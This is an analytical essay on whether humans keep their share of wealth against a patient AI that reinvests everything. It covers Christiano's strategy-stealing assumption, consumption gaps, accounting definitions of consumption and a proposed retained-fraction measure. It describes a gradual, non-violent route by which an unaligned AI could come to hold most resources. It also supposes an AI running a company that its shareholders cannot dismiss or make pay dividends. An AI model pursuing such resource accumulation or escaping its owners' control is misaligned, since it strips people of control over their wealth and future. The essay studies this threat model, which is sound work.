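# When human goals require growth: consumption, reinvestment and competition with patient AI

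## Patient AI and the share of wealth that humans keep

When machines can do most of the work that people now do for wages, income will come mainly from owning assets such as data centres, factories, land and patents. Economists and AI safety researchers have begun to ask who will own these assets, and whether humans as a group will keep their present share if AI systems also hold resources and pursue their own aims. One pessimistic answer is that humans could lose nearly all of their share even without war, fraud or a coup, because they spend part of their wealth on living. A patient AI, meaning one that values future benefits nearly as much as present ones, has little reason to spend anything now and can reinvest all of its wealth. If both earn the same return, the AI's share grows every year and eventually approaches the whole.

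Most of the force of this argument sits in one number, the fraction of their wealth that humans use up each year, and that number is harder to pin down than it looks. People eat, heat their houses and go on holiday. They also want to settle other planets, endow universities and see their grandchildren secure, and wants like these call for building up resources. (Whether a real AI would be as patient as the argument supposes is a separate matter, for later.)

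### The strategy-stealing assumption

The pessimistic argument began as an exception to a hopeful one. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagined that unaligned AI, meaning AI whose aims conflict with what humans want, controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. One might hope that at least 99% of the universe's resources would then end up serving human purposes, but it is unclear why they would if the AI is a better strategist.

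Christiano took the reason from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*. Taylor considers a game in which every player picks an action and the players then divide a fixed total. The game is symmetric, meaning that if two players swap actions, they swap shares and nothing else changes. Suppose the humans split into 99 groups, each the size of the AI, and every group independently plays whatever policy the AI chooses. Each of the 100 equivalent competitors then expects one hundredth of the total, so the humans together expect 99 hundredths. This holds whatever the unknown facts about the world turn out to be, and it doesn't require the 99 groups to share a secret that a small opponent could discover by spying.

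The theorem guarantees only a proportional share. It also assumes that the humans can find out what the AI is doing and copy it, which is harder outside the game, where a good move depends on one's circumstances. Taylor left open how to adapt someone else's strategy to one's own situation.

Christiano turned the missing step into an explicit assumption. He assumed that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of *flexible* influence. Influence is flexible if the humans can decide later what to do with it, which matters because they don't yet know what they want in the long run. A portfolio of shares, for example, gives its owners far more flexible influence than a finished monument does. The assumption looks sound for resource gathering, since an AI working for humans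 can make the same investments as an unaligned one and give humans the proceeds. Christiano did not claim to have a clean argument for the general case.

The players in Taylor's game want shares of the total and nothing else, and people are not like that. The eleventh entry on Christiano's list of ways in which the assumption could fail is about this difference. Suppose the AI invests everything it has, while humans invest a tenth of what they have and use the rest for present purposes. The AI puts in 1 unit and the humans put in 9.9, so the AI's part of the invested total is

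$$\frac{1}{1+9.9} \approx 9.2\%$$

or about 10% in Christiano's round figure. An owner of 1% of the resources has ended up with nearly a tenth of the long-run influence without outwitting anybody. Christiano guessed that human short-term preferences are mostly compatible with acquiring resources, and he said that he was not confident of it.

Christiano also thought that caring less about the long term would cost humans only "a one-time advantage" to the AI. In the comments under his post, Wei Dai, a regular writer on alignment, called this "too glib". Dai argued that if people would wish on reflection that they had given the far future more weight, even one loss could forfeit much of what the universe has to offer, and was not sure there would be only one. Christiano replied that he did worry about people failing to understand or care about the long-term future, and particularly that they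 would hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

### A loss that happens once and a loss that compounds

Dai's doubt about "one-time" turns on how human spending moves as human wealth grows.

Take the bad case first. Let humans and AI earn the same annual return $r$, and let them use up fractions $c_H$ and $c_A$ of their wealth each year. Human wealth $W_H$ then grows at the rate $r-c_H$ and AI wealth $W_A$ at the rate $r-c_A$. In the ratio of the two the return cancels:

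$$\frac{W_H(t)}{W_A(t)} = \frac{W_H(0)}{W_A(0)}\,e^{-(c_H-c_A)t}$$

The exponent contains only the time and the consumption gap, $c_H-c_A$. Starting from 99:1, the two sides reach parity when $e^{(c_H-c_A)t}=99$, so $t = \ln 99/(c_H-c_A) \approx 4.6/(c_H-c_A)$. This takes about 460 years if the gap is one percentage point a year, and about 92 years if it is five.

| Consumption gap | AI holds 10% | AI holds 50% | AI holds 90% |
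|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point a year | 240 years | 460 years | 679 years |
| 2 points a year | 120 years | 230 years | 340 years |
| 5 points a year | 48 years | 92 years | 136 years |

The starting lead has surprisingly little effect on the time to parity. If humans began with 999 parts to the AI's one, ten times the lead, a one-point gap would still bring parity after 691 years. Halving the gap doubles every figure in the table. An error in estimating $c_H$ therefore distorts the forecast more than a similar error in estimating who owns what today.

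Humans who fall behind in this model can still get richer. As long as $c_H$ stays below $r$, their wealth grows without limit while their share of the total goes to zero. The share still matters for Christiano's purposes because he thinks of the long-run outcome as a contest over a stock of resources, mostly distant stars, that saving can't much enlarge.

Now suppose that humans spend a fixed sum each year, $C$, and never raise it. A perpetual outlay of $C$ has a present value of $C/r$. It is as if humans had set that amount aside on the first day and reinvested all the rest. Against an AI that spends nothing, the ratio of human to AI wealth falls for a while and then levels off at

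$$\frac{W_H(0)-C/r}{W_A(0)}$$

Two spending plans with the same first-year budget can leave humans with different shares of wealth. In this example, humans own 99 units, the AI owns 1, and the return is 5%. Humans spend nine tenths of their first year's return, which is 4.455 units. If they hold spending at that level forever, its present value is 89.1 units, which leaves 9.9 to compound alongside the AI's 1. The AI's share settles at 9.2%, the same as in the calculation for Christiano's example. If humans instead keep spending nine tenths of each year's return as the return grows, $c_H$ is 4.5% of wealth, the AI's wealth equals theirs after about 102 years, and the human share keeps falling afterwards.

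Faster growth makes the second habit more expensive. At a return of 20%, spending nine tenths of it opens a gap of 18 percentage points, and parity comes after about 26 years. A return that high is plausible in this setting, since the economist Philip Trammell and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel expect interest rates in a fully automated economy to be many times higher than 5% (*Capital in the 22nd Century*, 2025).

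Trammell and Patel cite evidence that the rich save a larger share of their income than the poor, and that this share keeps rising all the way up the income scale. This is somewhat reassuring, since it suggests that as people get richer, their spending grows more slowly than their income. But a comparison of rich and poor people at one date is weak evidence about what people would do if everyone became rich together.

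### Why automation makes the model more realistic

The formula leaves out wages, taxes, death and inheritance, which would have made it badly wrong for most of history. Christiano made the same point in an earlier essay, *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation* (2014), which models the owners of resources as values instead of people. A value "controls" a resource when someone is using the resource in its service, and a politician's self-interest counts as a value just as utilitarianism does. Values focused mostly on the future favor investing, so the share held by all the others shrinks until extremely patient values hold the great majority of resources. After that, the distribution stays the same. Random losses don't change this, because if the world grows by 2% a year and accidents destroy 1% of everything, the net growth rate is 1% and everyone's share is unchanged.

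He called this model naïve and "empirically untenable", and traced most of its failures to the fact that the world's most important resources are people, and nobody controls the next generation. If 1% of people alive now share someone's values, their children may well not. He estimated that an owner of 1% of the world's capital collected only about 0.3% of world output, because most output went to workers as wages. Governments also tax and redistribute capital income, and when owners die, the managers and heirs who take over want slightly different things.

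Christiano argued that machine intelligence could reverse all of this. Owners could probably eventually set the values of the machines they build. Whoever owns 1% of the machines also collects 1% of the machines' wages, so wages no longer dilute a capital owner's share. An owner could design a manager with exactly the same values and keep that manager or its copies in charge indefinitely. And if machines gained political representation in proportion to their numbers, there would be no particular reason to expect redistribution to work against their values. He found this picture plausible "though very far from certain".

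Trammell and Patel reach a similar conclusion using ordinary growth economics. They start from Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more and earn better returns. They think he was wrong about the past because capital needed workers to use it. A third hammer, for example, is of little use to someone with two hands. As the rich accumulated capital, each extra unit earned less and each worker became more valuable, so interest rates fell and wages rose, which kept inequality in check. Capital's share of national income in developed countries has hovered between 20% and 40%.

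The correction stops under full automation. Trammell and Patel use the term for a world in which capital is abundant and machines could produce every good and service, or a close substitute for it. People might still work, even for high wages, but production would not need them. Robots would stay useful as their number grew, and nearly all income would go to whoever owned them. If everyone then paid the same tax rate, saved at the same rate, earned the same return and suffered no shocks, inequality would stabilise at a very high level. If saving rates differed persistently, for any reason, high savers would grow ever richer relative to everyone else.

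Trammell and Patel say the earth goes to those who start out richest, save most, invest for long-run growth and can bind themselves and their heirs to keep doing so. They are writing about families and foundations, but their reasoning requires only an owner and a saving rate, so it applies equally to an AI system that holds property. An AI may also find it easier than people do to make such a commitment binding. Trammell and Patel also expect large investors to earn higher returns than small ones, because some of the best investments are open only to big private buyers. The formula above assumes equal returns, so any such advantage would add directly to the gap in favour of whichever side had it.

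Frank Ramsey conjectured a version of this result in 1928. Mitra and Sorger (2013) proved that in a one-good economy whose households cannot borrow, the most patient household owns all the capital after some finite time. The others can still live on their wages, but automation would remove that income. Hayashi, an economist at Glasgow, says the outcome depends on the rate of return. If the rate falls as capital accumulates, only the most patient household stays wealthy. If it stays constant, some households' wealth shrinks towards zero or subsistence, while others' grows for ever. Full automation resembles the constant case, so fairly patient humans could become enormously rich and still lose almost all of their share of wealth.

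The most patient do not always end up owning everything. In *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, Bouché and Pakhnin model an economy where capital can substitute for labour and new people keep arriving with no inheritance. In the long run, either the most patient own everything or the less patient keep some capital too.

A more basic objection is that automation may never be as complete as the model requires. In Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht accepts that capital's share of income may well rise, perhaps to 70%, but points out that 100% is a much stronger claim. It requires either that machines replace people perfectly in every task, or that capital keeps earning more than savers demand, however much of it exists. Rapid progress makes the second condition harder to meet, because it makes last year's machines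 obsolete and so raises the cost of owning them. If he is right, humans will keep earning wages that the formula ignores, and their share of wealth will fall more slowly than the table shows, because the table's parity times assume full automation.

Politics could matter more than wages. Trammell and Patel disagree with Christiano here. As long as democracy lasts, they expect redistribution to become easier in one respect, because nobody needs to be rewarded for hard work any more and voters tend to see inherited capital as undeserved. But they worry that capital can move abroad. Suppose a government could take a fraction $\tau$ of all wealth each year and give the proceeds to humans, who keep consuming a fraction $c_H$ of their wealth. If $\tau$ were smaller than the consumption gap, the human share would stop falling at $\tau$ divided by the gap. With a 1% levy and a gap of five percentage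 points, humans would permanently keep a fifth of all wealth.

### What the gap has to count

Both the parity times and the levy sum depend on the consumption gap, and the formula takes $c_H$ as given. In a footnote to a proposal for making the rich spend a minimum amount each year, Trammell and Patel note that some people may "spend" in ways that are closer to investment, for example on research and development. This is a loophole for a regulator, and it also makes it harder to measure how fast humans lose ground to a patient AI, because spending that creates a productive asset does not reduce human wealth the way spending on dinner does.

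The time to parity depends heavily on which human spending is counted in $c_H$. Suppose statisticians find that humans spend 5% of their wealth each year and the AI spends nothing. According to the table, parity is then 92 years off. If four of those five points went into assets that kept their full value, still earned the market return and could be put to other uses, the gap would be only one point and parity would be 460 years off. If the four points bought things that nobody could ever redirect or sell, however grand, parity would still be 92 years off.

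## What counts as consumption and what as investment

Economists, tax lawyers and government statisticians all distinguish spending that uses up wealth from spending that builds it, but they define the two differently. The differences hardly matter for a feast, but the choice of definition can determine whether all the money spent on a rocket factory or a child's school fees counts as consumption or investment, which changes the size of the consumption gap.

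### What people enjoy and what they own

In welfare economics, which studies how well off people are, consumption is whatever enters a person's utility directly. Utility is a number that ranks outcomes by how much the person prefers them. If we write it as $U(x_1, x_2, \ldots)$, the items in brackets are consumption, and anything else the person buys matters only because it leads to more of them later. Bread is consumption. An oven usually matters only for the bread it will bake, though a keen baker may also value the oven itself.

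This definition is hard to apply because people can care about practically anything for its own sake. If an engineer delights in her rocket factory, buying it is partly consumption, whereas an investor who buys the same factory for its profits consumes nothing. Classifying a purchase this way therefore requires knowing why the buyer wanted it. Some economists also count wealth itself among the things people value directly, which a later section discusses.

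Henry Simons, an economist at the University of Chicago, had no patience with utility. To invoke it, he wrote, was only to say "that people consume what they consume". His own definition, from *Personal Income Taxation* (1938), relies on market prices. Shaviro (2025), in *The Rise, Fall, and Survival of the Haig-Simon Income Definition*, gives the wording: income is "the market value of rights exercised in consumption" plus "the change in the value of the store of property rights" over the period. Simons drew on Robert Haig, who in 1921 had defined income as the money value of "the net accretion to one's economic power", so economists speak of Haig-Simons income. With $Y$ for income, $C$ for consumption and $\Delta W$ for the change in net worth,

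$$Y = C + \Delta W, \qquad \text{so} \qquad C = Y - \Delta W$$

Someone who earns $100,000 and ends the year $30,000 richer has consumed $70,000, whether or not she enjoyed it.

The two definitions give different answers in a puzzle that Simons took from the German writer Kleinwächter. An ordinary officer and the sovereign's aide-de-camp receive the same pay, but the aide also gets rooms in the palace, food from the royal table, horses and evenings at the opera. If the aide detests opera, he consumes a great deal of it at market prices but none, or even a negative amount, in terms of utility. Simons called the problem "clearly hopeless" and moved on. Shaviro thinks that Simons assumed the difficulty away, but that this does little harm because nobody needs a pure definition of income to make tax policy.

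The Haig-Simons definition is the more useful of the two for asking who ends up owning the world. "Economic power" is close to what Christiano means by influence, and the change in net worth affects next year's share of wealth. But the definition has two gaps that matter here.

Market prices don't always show whether missing wealth was consumed or lost. Suppose an heiress has an income of $100 million before any losses and puts all of it into a rocket factory that would sell for only $60 million. If she made a bad business decision, her income was really $60 million and she consumed nothing. If the factory is her hobby, her income was $100 million and she consumed $40 million. Market prices are the same in both cases, so the classification depends on her motive. Her future share of wealth is also the same, because the $40 million is gone either way.

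The definition also counts only property rights. A young doctor's skills may be worth millions in future earnings, but she can't sell them, and they don't appear in her net worth. Her parents' spending on her education therefore looks like pure consumption, even if it was their best investment.

### Whose consumption is a gift?

Nobody disputes that a donor has less money after giving some away. Tax theorists disagree about whether the donor has consumed it.

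Simons counted a gift as consumption by the giver. Because a gift is voluntary, he thought it resembled any other purchase that pleases the buyer, and he would not have let donors deduct it from their income. He would also have taxed the recipient, whom the gift makes better off, and he accepted that this counted the same money twice. His reasons were partly practical, since a tax office that exempts gifts must judge the giver's intent to tell a present from a payment. Shaviro thinks the practical point is sound, although few tax scholars have adopted the proposal.

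William Andrews took the other side in his 1972 article *Personal Deductions in an Ideal Income Tax*. His ideal tax base was the personal consumption and accumulation of real goods and services, and he defined personal consumption to exclude charitable contributions and medical expenses. In *Why is Charitable Activity Tax-Protected?*, Philanthropy Roundtable, an advocacy group for donors, gives a simpler version of the argument. If you buy a pint of ice cream and eat it, you consume part of your income, but if you give the money to a cancer hospital instead, the patient consumes it.

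The Tax Foundation's *The ‘Tax Base’ Justification for the Charitable Deduction* (2005) rejects this reasoning but still defends the tax deduction for gifts, as a subsidy for public goods that charities could not otherwise afford to produce. The Harvard economist and legal scholar Louis Kaplow argues that the taxation of gifts should depend mainly on how giving benefits or harms third parties. Governments can adjust the income tax to offset most other effects.

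Tax theorists can leave the dispute open because they want to know how much each person should pay. The consumption gap concerns humans as a group, and Simons's double counting produces absurd totals for a group. If ten people stand in a circle and each hands $100 to the neighbour on the left, Simons's method counts each of them as receiving $100 of income and consuming $100. Their total consumption is then $1,000, even though all ten have exactly the money they started with.

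A gift from one person to another should cancel out of the human total. Consumption comes later, when somebody uses up what the money buys, and the donor's pleasure in giving doesn't use up anything more. Andrews's accounting suits this purpose better than Simons's, whichever of them was right about taxes. A gift to an AI system that holds its own property wouldn't cancel out, because the money leaves human hands.

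### The rules of the national accounts

Official figures for a country's consumption follow the System of National Accounts, the international standard for calculating GDP. The latest edition, the United Nations' *System of National Accounts 2025* (2025), keeps the basic theory of the 2008 edition. Few countries will apply it soon, since the IMF's *SNA and BPM Implementation Plan* (2026) sets 2029–30 as the target for adoption.

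The rulebook distinguishes final consumption from capital formation. UN Statistics Division's *Use of income accounts*, a draft chapter of the new edition, defines a consumption good or service as one that households, governments, the central bank or non-profits serving households use to satisfy people's needs or wants directly, without transforming it further in production. Capital formation consists mostly of acquiring fixed assets, which UN Statistics Division's *Capital account* defines as produced assets used in production, repeatedly or continuously, for more than a year. A heap of coal may last for centuries, but it isn't a fixed asset because it can be burned only once.

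These definitions are clear, and they lead to some strange places.

When a family buys a car, the full price counts as consumption, even if the family could sell the car next week for nearly as much, whereas a taxi firm's purchase of the same car counts as investment. By the same logic, a family's own ship for flying to Mars would be a consumer durable, like a yacht.

The house that the family built on arrival would be an investment, though. The accounts treat homeowners as producing housing services for themselves, so the home is a fixed asset and the owners consume only the service it provides each year. The UN Statistics Division's *Introduction* explains why statisticians don't extend this treatment to cooking, cleaning and the other services that households produce for themselves. Including them would swamp the market figures, and everyone who did such work would count as self-employed,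 making unemployment virtually impossible by definition. It describes the boundary as a deliberate compromise.

Research has counted as capital formation since the 2008 edition of the System of National Accounts, alongside software and artistic originals that producers use. The new edition adds data, which the UN Statistics Division expected to be one of the few changes with a noticeable effect on GDP. A revision can therefore reclassify a running cost as an investment even when spending stays the same.

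National accounts currently treat schooling as consumption, but they treat a company's training of an AI model as investment because it produces software. School fees paid by parents are final consumption. So is free state schooling, which the accounts record as government expenditure and as the household's actual consumption. The accounts count the school building as a fixed asset but not the pupils' skills. The drafts suggest supplementary accounts for education and training, and the UN Statistics Division lists human capital among the harder things to bring inside the boundary.

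The accounts treat a donation to a non-profit clinic as a transfer and record the clinic's use of the money separately. When the clinic spends it on nurses and medicine for patients who don't pay, the accounts record final consumption expenditure by the clinic and actual final consumption by the patients' households. When the clinic builds a ward, the accounts record capital formation. If the donor's terms oblige the clinic to acquire a building, the donation is a capital transfer, which lowers the donor's net worth and raises the clinic's. If it is unclear whether a transfer is capital or current, statisticians treat it as current, meaning that it passes through income.

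The most important rule for a comparison with AI is that corporations, apart from the central bank, have no final consumption. When a company buys food or electricity, the accounts record the purchase as an input to production or as pay in kind for its staff. A company's saving therefore equals its disposable income by definition, apart from an adjustment for pensions.

If AI systems held their wealth through companies, official figures would put their consumption at zero, whatever they did with the money. An AI that spent a billion dollars on computing power to contemplate prime numbers would have a saving rate of 100%, the same as one that built power stations. The cost of the computing would be recorded as lower income, not as consumption. A consumption gap calculated by subtracting this zero from household consumption would therefore partly reflect an accounting convention about companies.

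### Food for people and electricity for machines

The economist Anton Korinek thinks the convention is built into economic theory as well as company accounts. In *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (2018), he imagines an observer from another galaxy who finds humans and machines interacting on Earth and can't tell which of them is in charge. Standard economics assumes from the start that humans are agents, who "absorb" consumption spending and supply labour, while machines are objects, which absorb investment spending and supply capital services.

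Korinek's alternative treats both as entities that absorb resources to maintain themselves, improve themselves or multiply. As he put it in an article from the Darden School of Business, "Humans consume food and machines absorb electricity", and the basic economic function is the same. His model divides each period's output between them:

$$X^h_t + X^m_t = Y_t = F\left(A^h L^h_t,\; A^m L^m_t,\; T\right)$$

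$X^h$ and $X^m$ are the resources humans and machines absorb, and $Y$ is total output. Output depends on the work each supplies ($L$), on how productive that work is ($A$), and on a factor nobody can reproduce, such as land or energy ($T$). The population of each kind of entity, $N^i$, grows according to its own function, $N^{i\prime} = G^i(\cdot)\,N^i$. These equations don't require machines to be conscious. Korinek concludes that an economy of machines, run by and for machines, is feasible.

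Ordinary accounting is biased in how it treats the upkeep of people and machines. When a worker eats dinner and replaces the energy she used during the day, statisticians record final consumption, but when a data centre replaces a burnt-out processor, they record investment that offsets depreciation. An AI that "consumes nothing" still needs power, cooling and new chips, so a fair comparison would either count this upkeep as the AI's consumption or leave out the food, shelter and medicine that keep humans going.

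Korinek also points out that the goods machines absorb tend to fall in price faster than the goods humans absorb. The same investment therefore earns a higher real return for a machine than for a person. Shares of wealth at market prices don't show this difference.

But his framework can't replace the other definitions here, because he deliberately leaves property rights out of it. When a human saver pays for a data centre, the resources go into $X^m$, just as they would if the machines owned themselves. Machines could absorb 99% of output whether humans owned all of them or none. Absorption also doesn't distinguish between the things people take in, so a banquet and a course of antibiotics both enter $X^h$, although they may affect $N^h$ very differently.

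### Four outlays under four definitions

The table shows how each definition classifies a feast, a factory that makes rockets for sale, a gift to a non-profit clinic, and a child's schooling.

| Outlay | Welfare economics | Haig-Simons | National accounts | Korinek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A feast | Consumption | Consumption | Final consumption | Absorption by humans |
| A rocket factory | Investment, unless the owner also values it for itself | Investment up to its resale value; the rest is consumption or a loss | Capital formation | Absorption by machines |
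| A gift to a clinic | Consumption by the patients, and by the donor if giving is a pleasure | Consumption by the donor for Simons, but not for Andrews | A transfer, which the clinic then spends on consumption or on capital | Absorption by humans, apart from the equipment |
| A child's schooling | Consumption so far as anyone enjoys it, investment so far as it pays off later | Consumption, since nobody can sell the skills | Final consumption, apart from the building | Absorption by humans, who improve themselves |

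The feast is the only row that every definition classifies the same way. Classifications vary in the other rows because each definition uses a different criterion. Welfare economics classifies by what people care about, and Haig-Simons by what they still own afterwards. The national accounts classify by who uses a thing and whether they use it in production, and Korinek by what kind of entity takes it in.

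The formula in the pessimistic argument about patient AI depends only on how much wealth remains after each year's spending. This is closest to the Haig-Simons idea, provided that gifts between humans cancel out. Yet when people explain why humans would spend and an AI would not, they usually appeal to the welfare idea that humans want things now, for their own sake. Many purchases that people want for their own sake do not reduce their wealth, though it is easy to assume that they do.

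### Wanting something for itself and having something left

Philosophers call an end *final* if someone wants it for its own sake, and *instrumental* if someone wants it for what it leads to. Whether a purchase serves a final end depends on the buyer's reasons, not on whether usable resources remain after the money is spent. This gives four cases, since a purchase can only serve a final end, only leave usable resources behind, do both or do neither.

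| | Leaves usable resources | Leaves little or nothing usable |
|---|---|---|
| **The buyer wants it for itself** | A monument that is also a power station; a rocket factory whose owner longs to see people on Mars; a painting that a collector loves and could resell | A feast; a holiday; a statue cut into a cliff |
| **The buyer wants it only for what it leads to** | A data centre; rented farmland; a government bond | Night guards; a lawsuit; an oil well that turns out to be dry |

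The ordinary distinction between consumption and investment works well enough for a feast or a bond, but neither word fits a monument well. Suppose a country wants a colossal dam as a memorial to its war dead, and its citizens would build it even if no water ran through it. Water does run through it, and the turbines supply electricity that the country can sell, use to run factories or put to some purpose nobody has thought of yet. The dam is consumption in welfare terms, but most of the spending on it may do as much for the country's share of the world's wealth as spending on an ordinary power station.

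Some final ends require assets like these. An end is *expansive* if people want it for its own sake and can pursue it only by acquiring or building productive resources. Individual outlays toward an expansive end may count as either consumption or investment. Somebody who wants a city on Mars has to buy a rocket factory, which lasts, and a lot of propellant, which gets used up. So having an expansive end doesn't by itself make someone a good saver, and they can go broke pursuing it.

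A patient AI also faces costs like the guards, the lawsuit and the dry well. It may have no interest in feasts, but it can still need protection against theft and taxation, it can lose in court, and some of its investments will fail. Nobody wants this spending for its own sake, and it produces nothing new. An AI can't avoid these costs simply by having no present desires.

If only surviving resources affect the share of wealth, we can ignore what people want when drawing up this year's balance sheet, but motives still affect what owners do next. A bondholder will sell as soon as something better comes along. A family that loves its ancestral farm may refuse every offer, and a country may keep its memorial dam running long after solar panels have made it a waste of money. Should a resource count as usable if its owner would never agree to use it differently?

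Christiano's notion of flexible influence suggests that it should, because such influence depends on whether the owner *can* decide later. The family could still sell, and the grandchildren might. A forecast of how much humans will save has to account for this kind of stubbornness, but a prediction about people's choices shouldn't change the value of the farm.

A single project can be part consumption and part investment. A memorial dam's turbines and reservoir are useful to anyone, but a buyer who cared only about electricity would pay nothing extra for its carved names and granite facing, which are useful only to people who want a memorial.

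## Measuring how much of a purchase remains as usable wealth

A memorial dam is partly consumption and partly investment, so counting its whole cost as either one will give the wrong figure for the builders' future wealth. It is better to measure what fraction of the cost the owners still hold in a form they can use for something else. Economists have no standard name for this fraction. The measure below is new, derived from the formula for shares of wealth, and untested on real budgets.

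### From the share formula to the retained fraction

Suppose humans own wealth $W_H$, earn the market return $r$ on it, and spend a fraction $s_i$ of it each year on outlays of type $i$, such as food or space settlement. An outlay that costs $K_i$ leaves behind flexible influence with a market value of $V_i$. Its *retained fraction* is

$$\rho_i = \frac{V_i}{K_i}$$

Over the year, human wealth gains the return, loses the money spent, and gets back whatever the outlays leave behind:

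$$\Delta W_H = \Big(r - \sum_i s_i + \sum_i \rho_i s_i\Big)W_H = \Big(r - \sum_i s_i(1-\rho_i)\Big)W_H$$

The last sum takes the place of $c_H$ in the share formula. It is the *effective consumption rate*, the fraction of their wealth that humans use up each year. A group that spent 30% of its wealth annually on things that kept their full value would have an effective rate of zero and would lose no share of wealth to a patient AI.

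A lasting asset takes one more step. Suppose a settlement costs 100 to build and then yields 6 a year for ever, after upkeep, while the market return is 10%. An investor who wants 6 a year can get it in the market for 60, so nobody who cares only about income would pay more than 60 for the settlement. Its retained fraction is 0.6. For an asset that yields $y$ a year per unit of cost,

$$\rho = \frac{y/r}{1} = \frac{y}{r}$$

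The settlement pays for itself within 17 years, but in that time 100 units in the market would have grown to about 505. The settlement's income, reinvested as it arrived, would have grown to 243, and the settlement itself would still be worth 60. The total is 303, or 60% of 505. This ratio is the same after any number of years, so the builders never make up the loss in relative terms.

If the yield falls by a fraction $\delta$ each year, the formula becomes $y/(r+\delta)$, and if it grows at a rate $g$ below $r$, $y/(r-g)$. For the same settlement, the fraction retained is only 0.4 if income shrinks by 5% a year and 1 if it grows by 4% a year. So a forecast of a settlement's income in its second century can matter as much as its present accounts. The fraction can also exceed one, which means that the purchase was a better investment than the market.

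The market return matters just as much, and automation would probably raise it. At a 20% market return, the settlement retains 0.3 instead of 0.6, unless automation also raises the settlement's yield. Trammell and Patel give cheap housing as an example of an asset whose yield might not keep up. The poorest half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in real estate, mostly their own homes, and a cheap house isn't used to make or power computers and robots. If its rent stays the same while other assets earn several times more, its owner's share of total wealth falls, even though the house is as good as before.

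Things that people both own and enjoy raise a question of timing. The US Treasury faced it when designing a consumption tax, the second of two model tax systems in its *Blueprints for Basic Tax Reform* (1977). A draft chapter, *A Model Cash Flow Tax*, gives the example of someone who buys a car for $4,000 and sells it three years later for $2,000. Using the car has cost him $2,000 plus the interest he could have earned. At a 10% return, $2,000 in three years is worth about $1,503 today, so the purchase retains 0.38 of its price if he sells as planned.

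On the day after the purchase, though, he could still sell the car for much more. An accountant can charge the whole loss at once, or record the car as an asset and charge depreciation and lost interest each year. Both methods give the same present value. The Treasury draft recommended taxing the full price as immediate consumption, because tracking the annual charges would have made the tax needlessly complicated. The annual method is better for measuring shares of wealth, because the owner can still sell the car until he has used it up. The same method applies to the settlement. If its inhabitants spend the 6 a year on feasts, that spending is consumption in the years when the feasts happen and doesn't reduce the retained fraction of the original purchase.

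### Three conditions for counting value as retained

Value counts as retained if the asset produces resources, people with the relevant values control it, and they can put the asset or what it produces to other uses. An asset can meet any two of these conditions without meeting the third.

Low yield alone could keep a large domed hall on Mars from counting as usable wealth. The settlers own it and could use it as a school, a chapel or a workshop. But if each of these uses costs more in air and repairs than it is worth to anybody, the hall adds nothing to their resources.

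People can easily lose control of their wealth without noticing. Suppose people own all the shares in a profitable data-centre company that an AI runs, and nobody can dismiss the AI or make it pay a dividend. The company could invest in anything, but only the AI's aims determine what it invests in, so the shareholders are rich only on paper. Christiano stressed the need for control in the comments under his post. He wanted an AI that earned money for him to ensure that he would also "remain in control of that company and its profits". By this test, wealth that an obedient AI manages for people still counts as human wealth.

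Control can also weaken by degrees, as it does in ordinary companies. *Corporate governance and the value of cash holdings* (2007) estimates that investors value a dollar of cash inside a poorly governed firm at only 42 to 88 cents. Other finance researchers have questioned the method, so the size of the discount is uncertain. But cash can be spent on almost anything, so if shareholders discount it, they probably don't trust the people who will spend it.

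Suppose an asset fails only on other uses, such as a geothermal plant that powers a memorial light on a remote island. It generates electricity every day and the islanders control it. But they have no other use for the electricity, no cable could carry it to anyone who does, and the equipment would cost more to remove than it would sell for. None of the purchase therefore remains as usable wealth, however long the plant runs.

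A legal document can have the same effect as the missing cable. For example, a deed that commits the income from a trust to fireworks forever prevents anyone from using that income for something else. Trammell and Patel expect families to make more use of trusts that leave money to descendants without letting them spend it quickly. These trusts keep most of their flexibility because the trustees can still move the money between investments and the heirs can eventually choose what to buy.

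Market prices reflect two of the conditions fairly well, since nobody would pay much for the Martian hall or the island's power plant. They are much less informative about control, because a data centre would sell for the same price whether a pension fund or an unaligned AI owned it.

Most real assets can change use at some cost. *Asset Specificity of Nonfinancial Firms*, by Kermani and Ma, measured this cost for American businesses using reports from 2000 to 2018. Companies that reorganise in bankruptcy must file these reports, which estimate what their assets would fetch in a sale. In the average industry, buildings and equipment would fetch 35% of their net book value, which is purchase price minus depreciation. The figure was above 60% in transport services and below 10% in personal services. The range was wider for inventories, from almost 90% for car dealers to less than 20% for restaurants.

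Buildings and equipment lost the most value when they were hard to move, custom-made or quick to wear out. These features explained nearly 40% of the differences between industries, and the estimates imply that equipment with none of them would sell for about its full book value. A base on another planet would be at least hard to move and custom-made.

Know-how is harder to measure. A space programme leaves patents and software as well as launch pads, and Kermani and Ma found that intangible assets like these recover about as much in a sale as physical ones. Payne, Mann and Sloan (2026) object that this result arises because the data include money recovered from assets that never appeared on the balance sheet but leave out what the companies spent creating them. An estimate of the retained fraction would make the same mistake if it counted the value of a successful patent but not the cost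 of all the research that failed.

### Gifts and payments between people

Suppose a grandmother gives her grandson $1,000, and he spends $200 on a concert and invests $800. The gift itself left human wealth unchanged, but the concert reduced it by $200, so 0.8 of the gift remained as usable wealth.

The rule is to ignore the transfer and count what the recipient uses up. *A Model Cash Flow Tax* follows the same principle. People can consume what they receive, save it or give it away, so givers deduct their gifts and recipients add them to their own receipts. The draft makes an exception for people helped by charities, who pay no tax on the help because it rarely comes as cash and is often hard to value. A tax can make this exception, but an estimate of human wealth can't, because food from a charity is used up just as other food is. The draft would also have left a charity's endowment earnings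 untaxed. An estimate of human wealth should likewise not count those earnings as consumption, since nobody has used them up while they remain in the fund.

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the national accounts, already applies part of the rule. Its *Personal Consumption Expenditures* (2019) explains that sales of used goods between households drop out of the total because the buyer's spending and the seller's receipts cancel. A donation cancels in the same way. A retained fraction of 0.3 for charitable giving therefore means that, after the gift, charities and the people they help use up $70 of every $100 donated and keep $30 in buildings, funds or skills.

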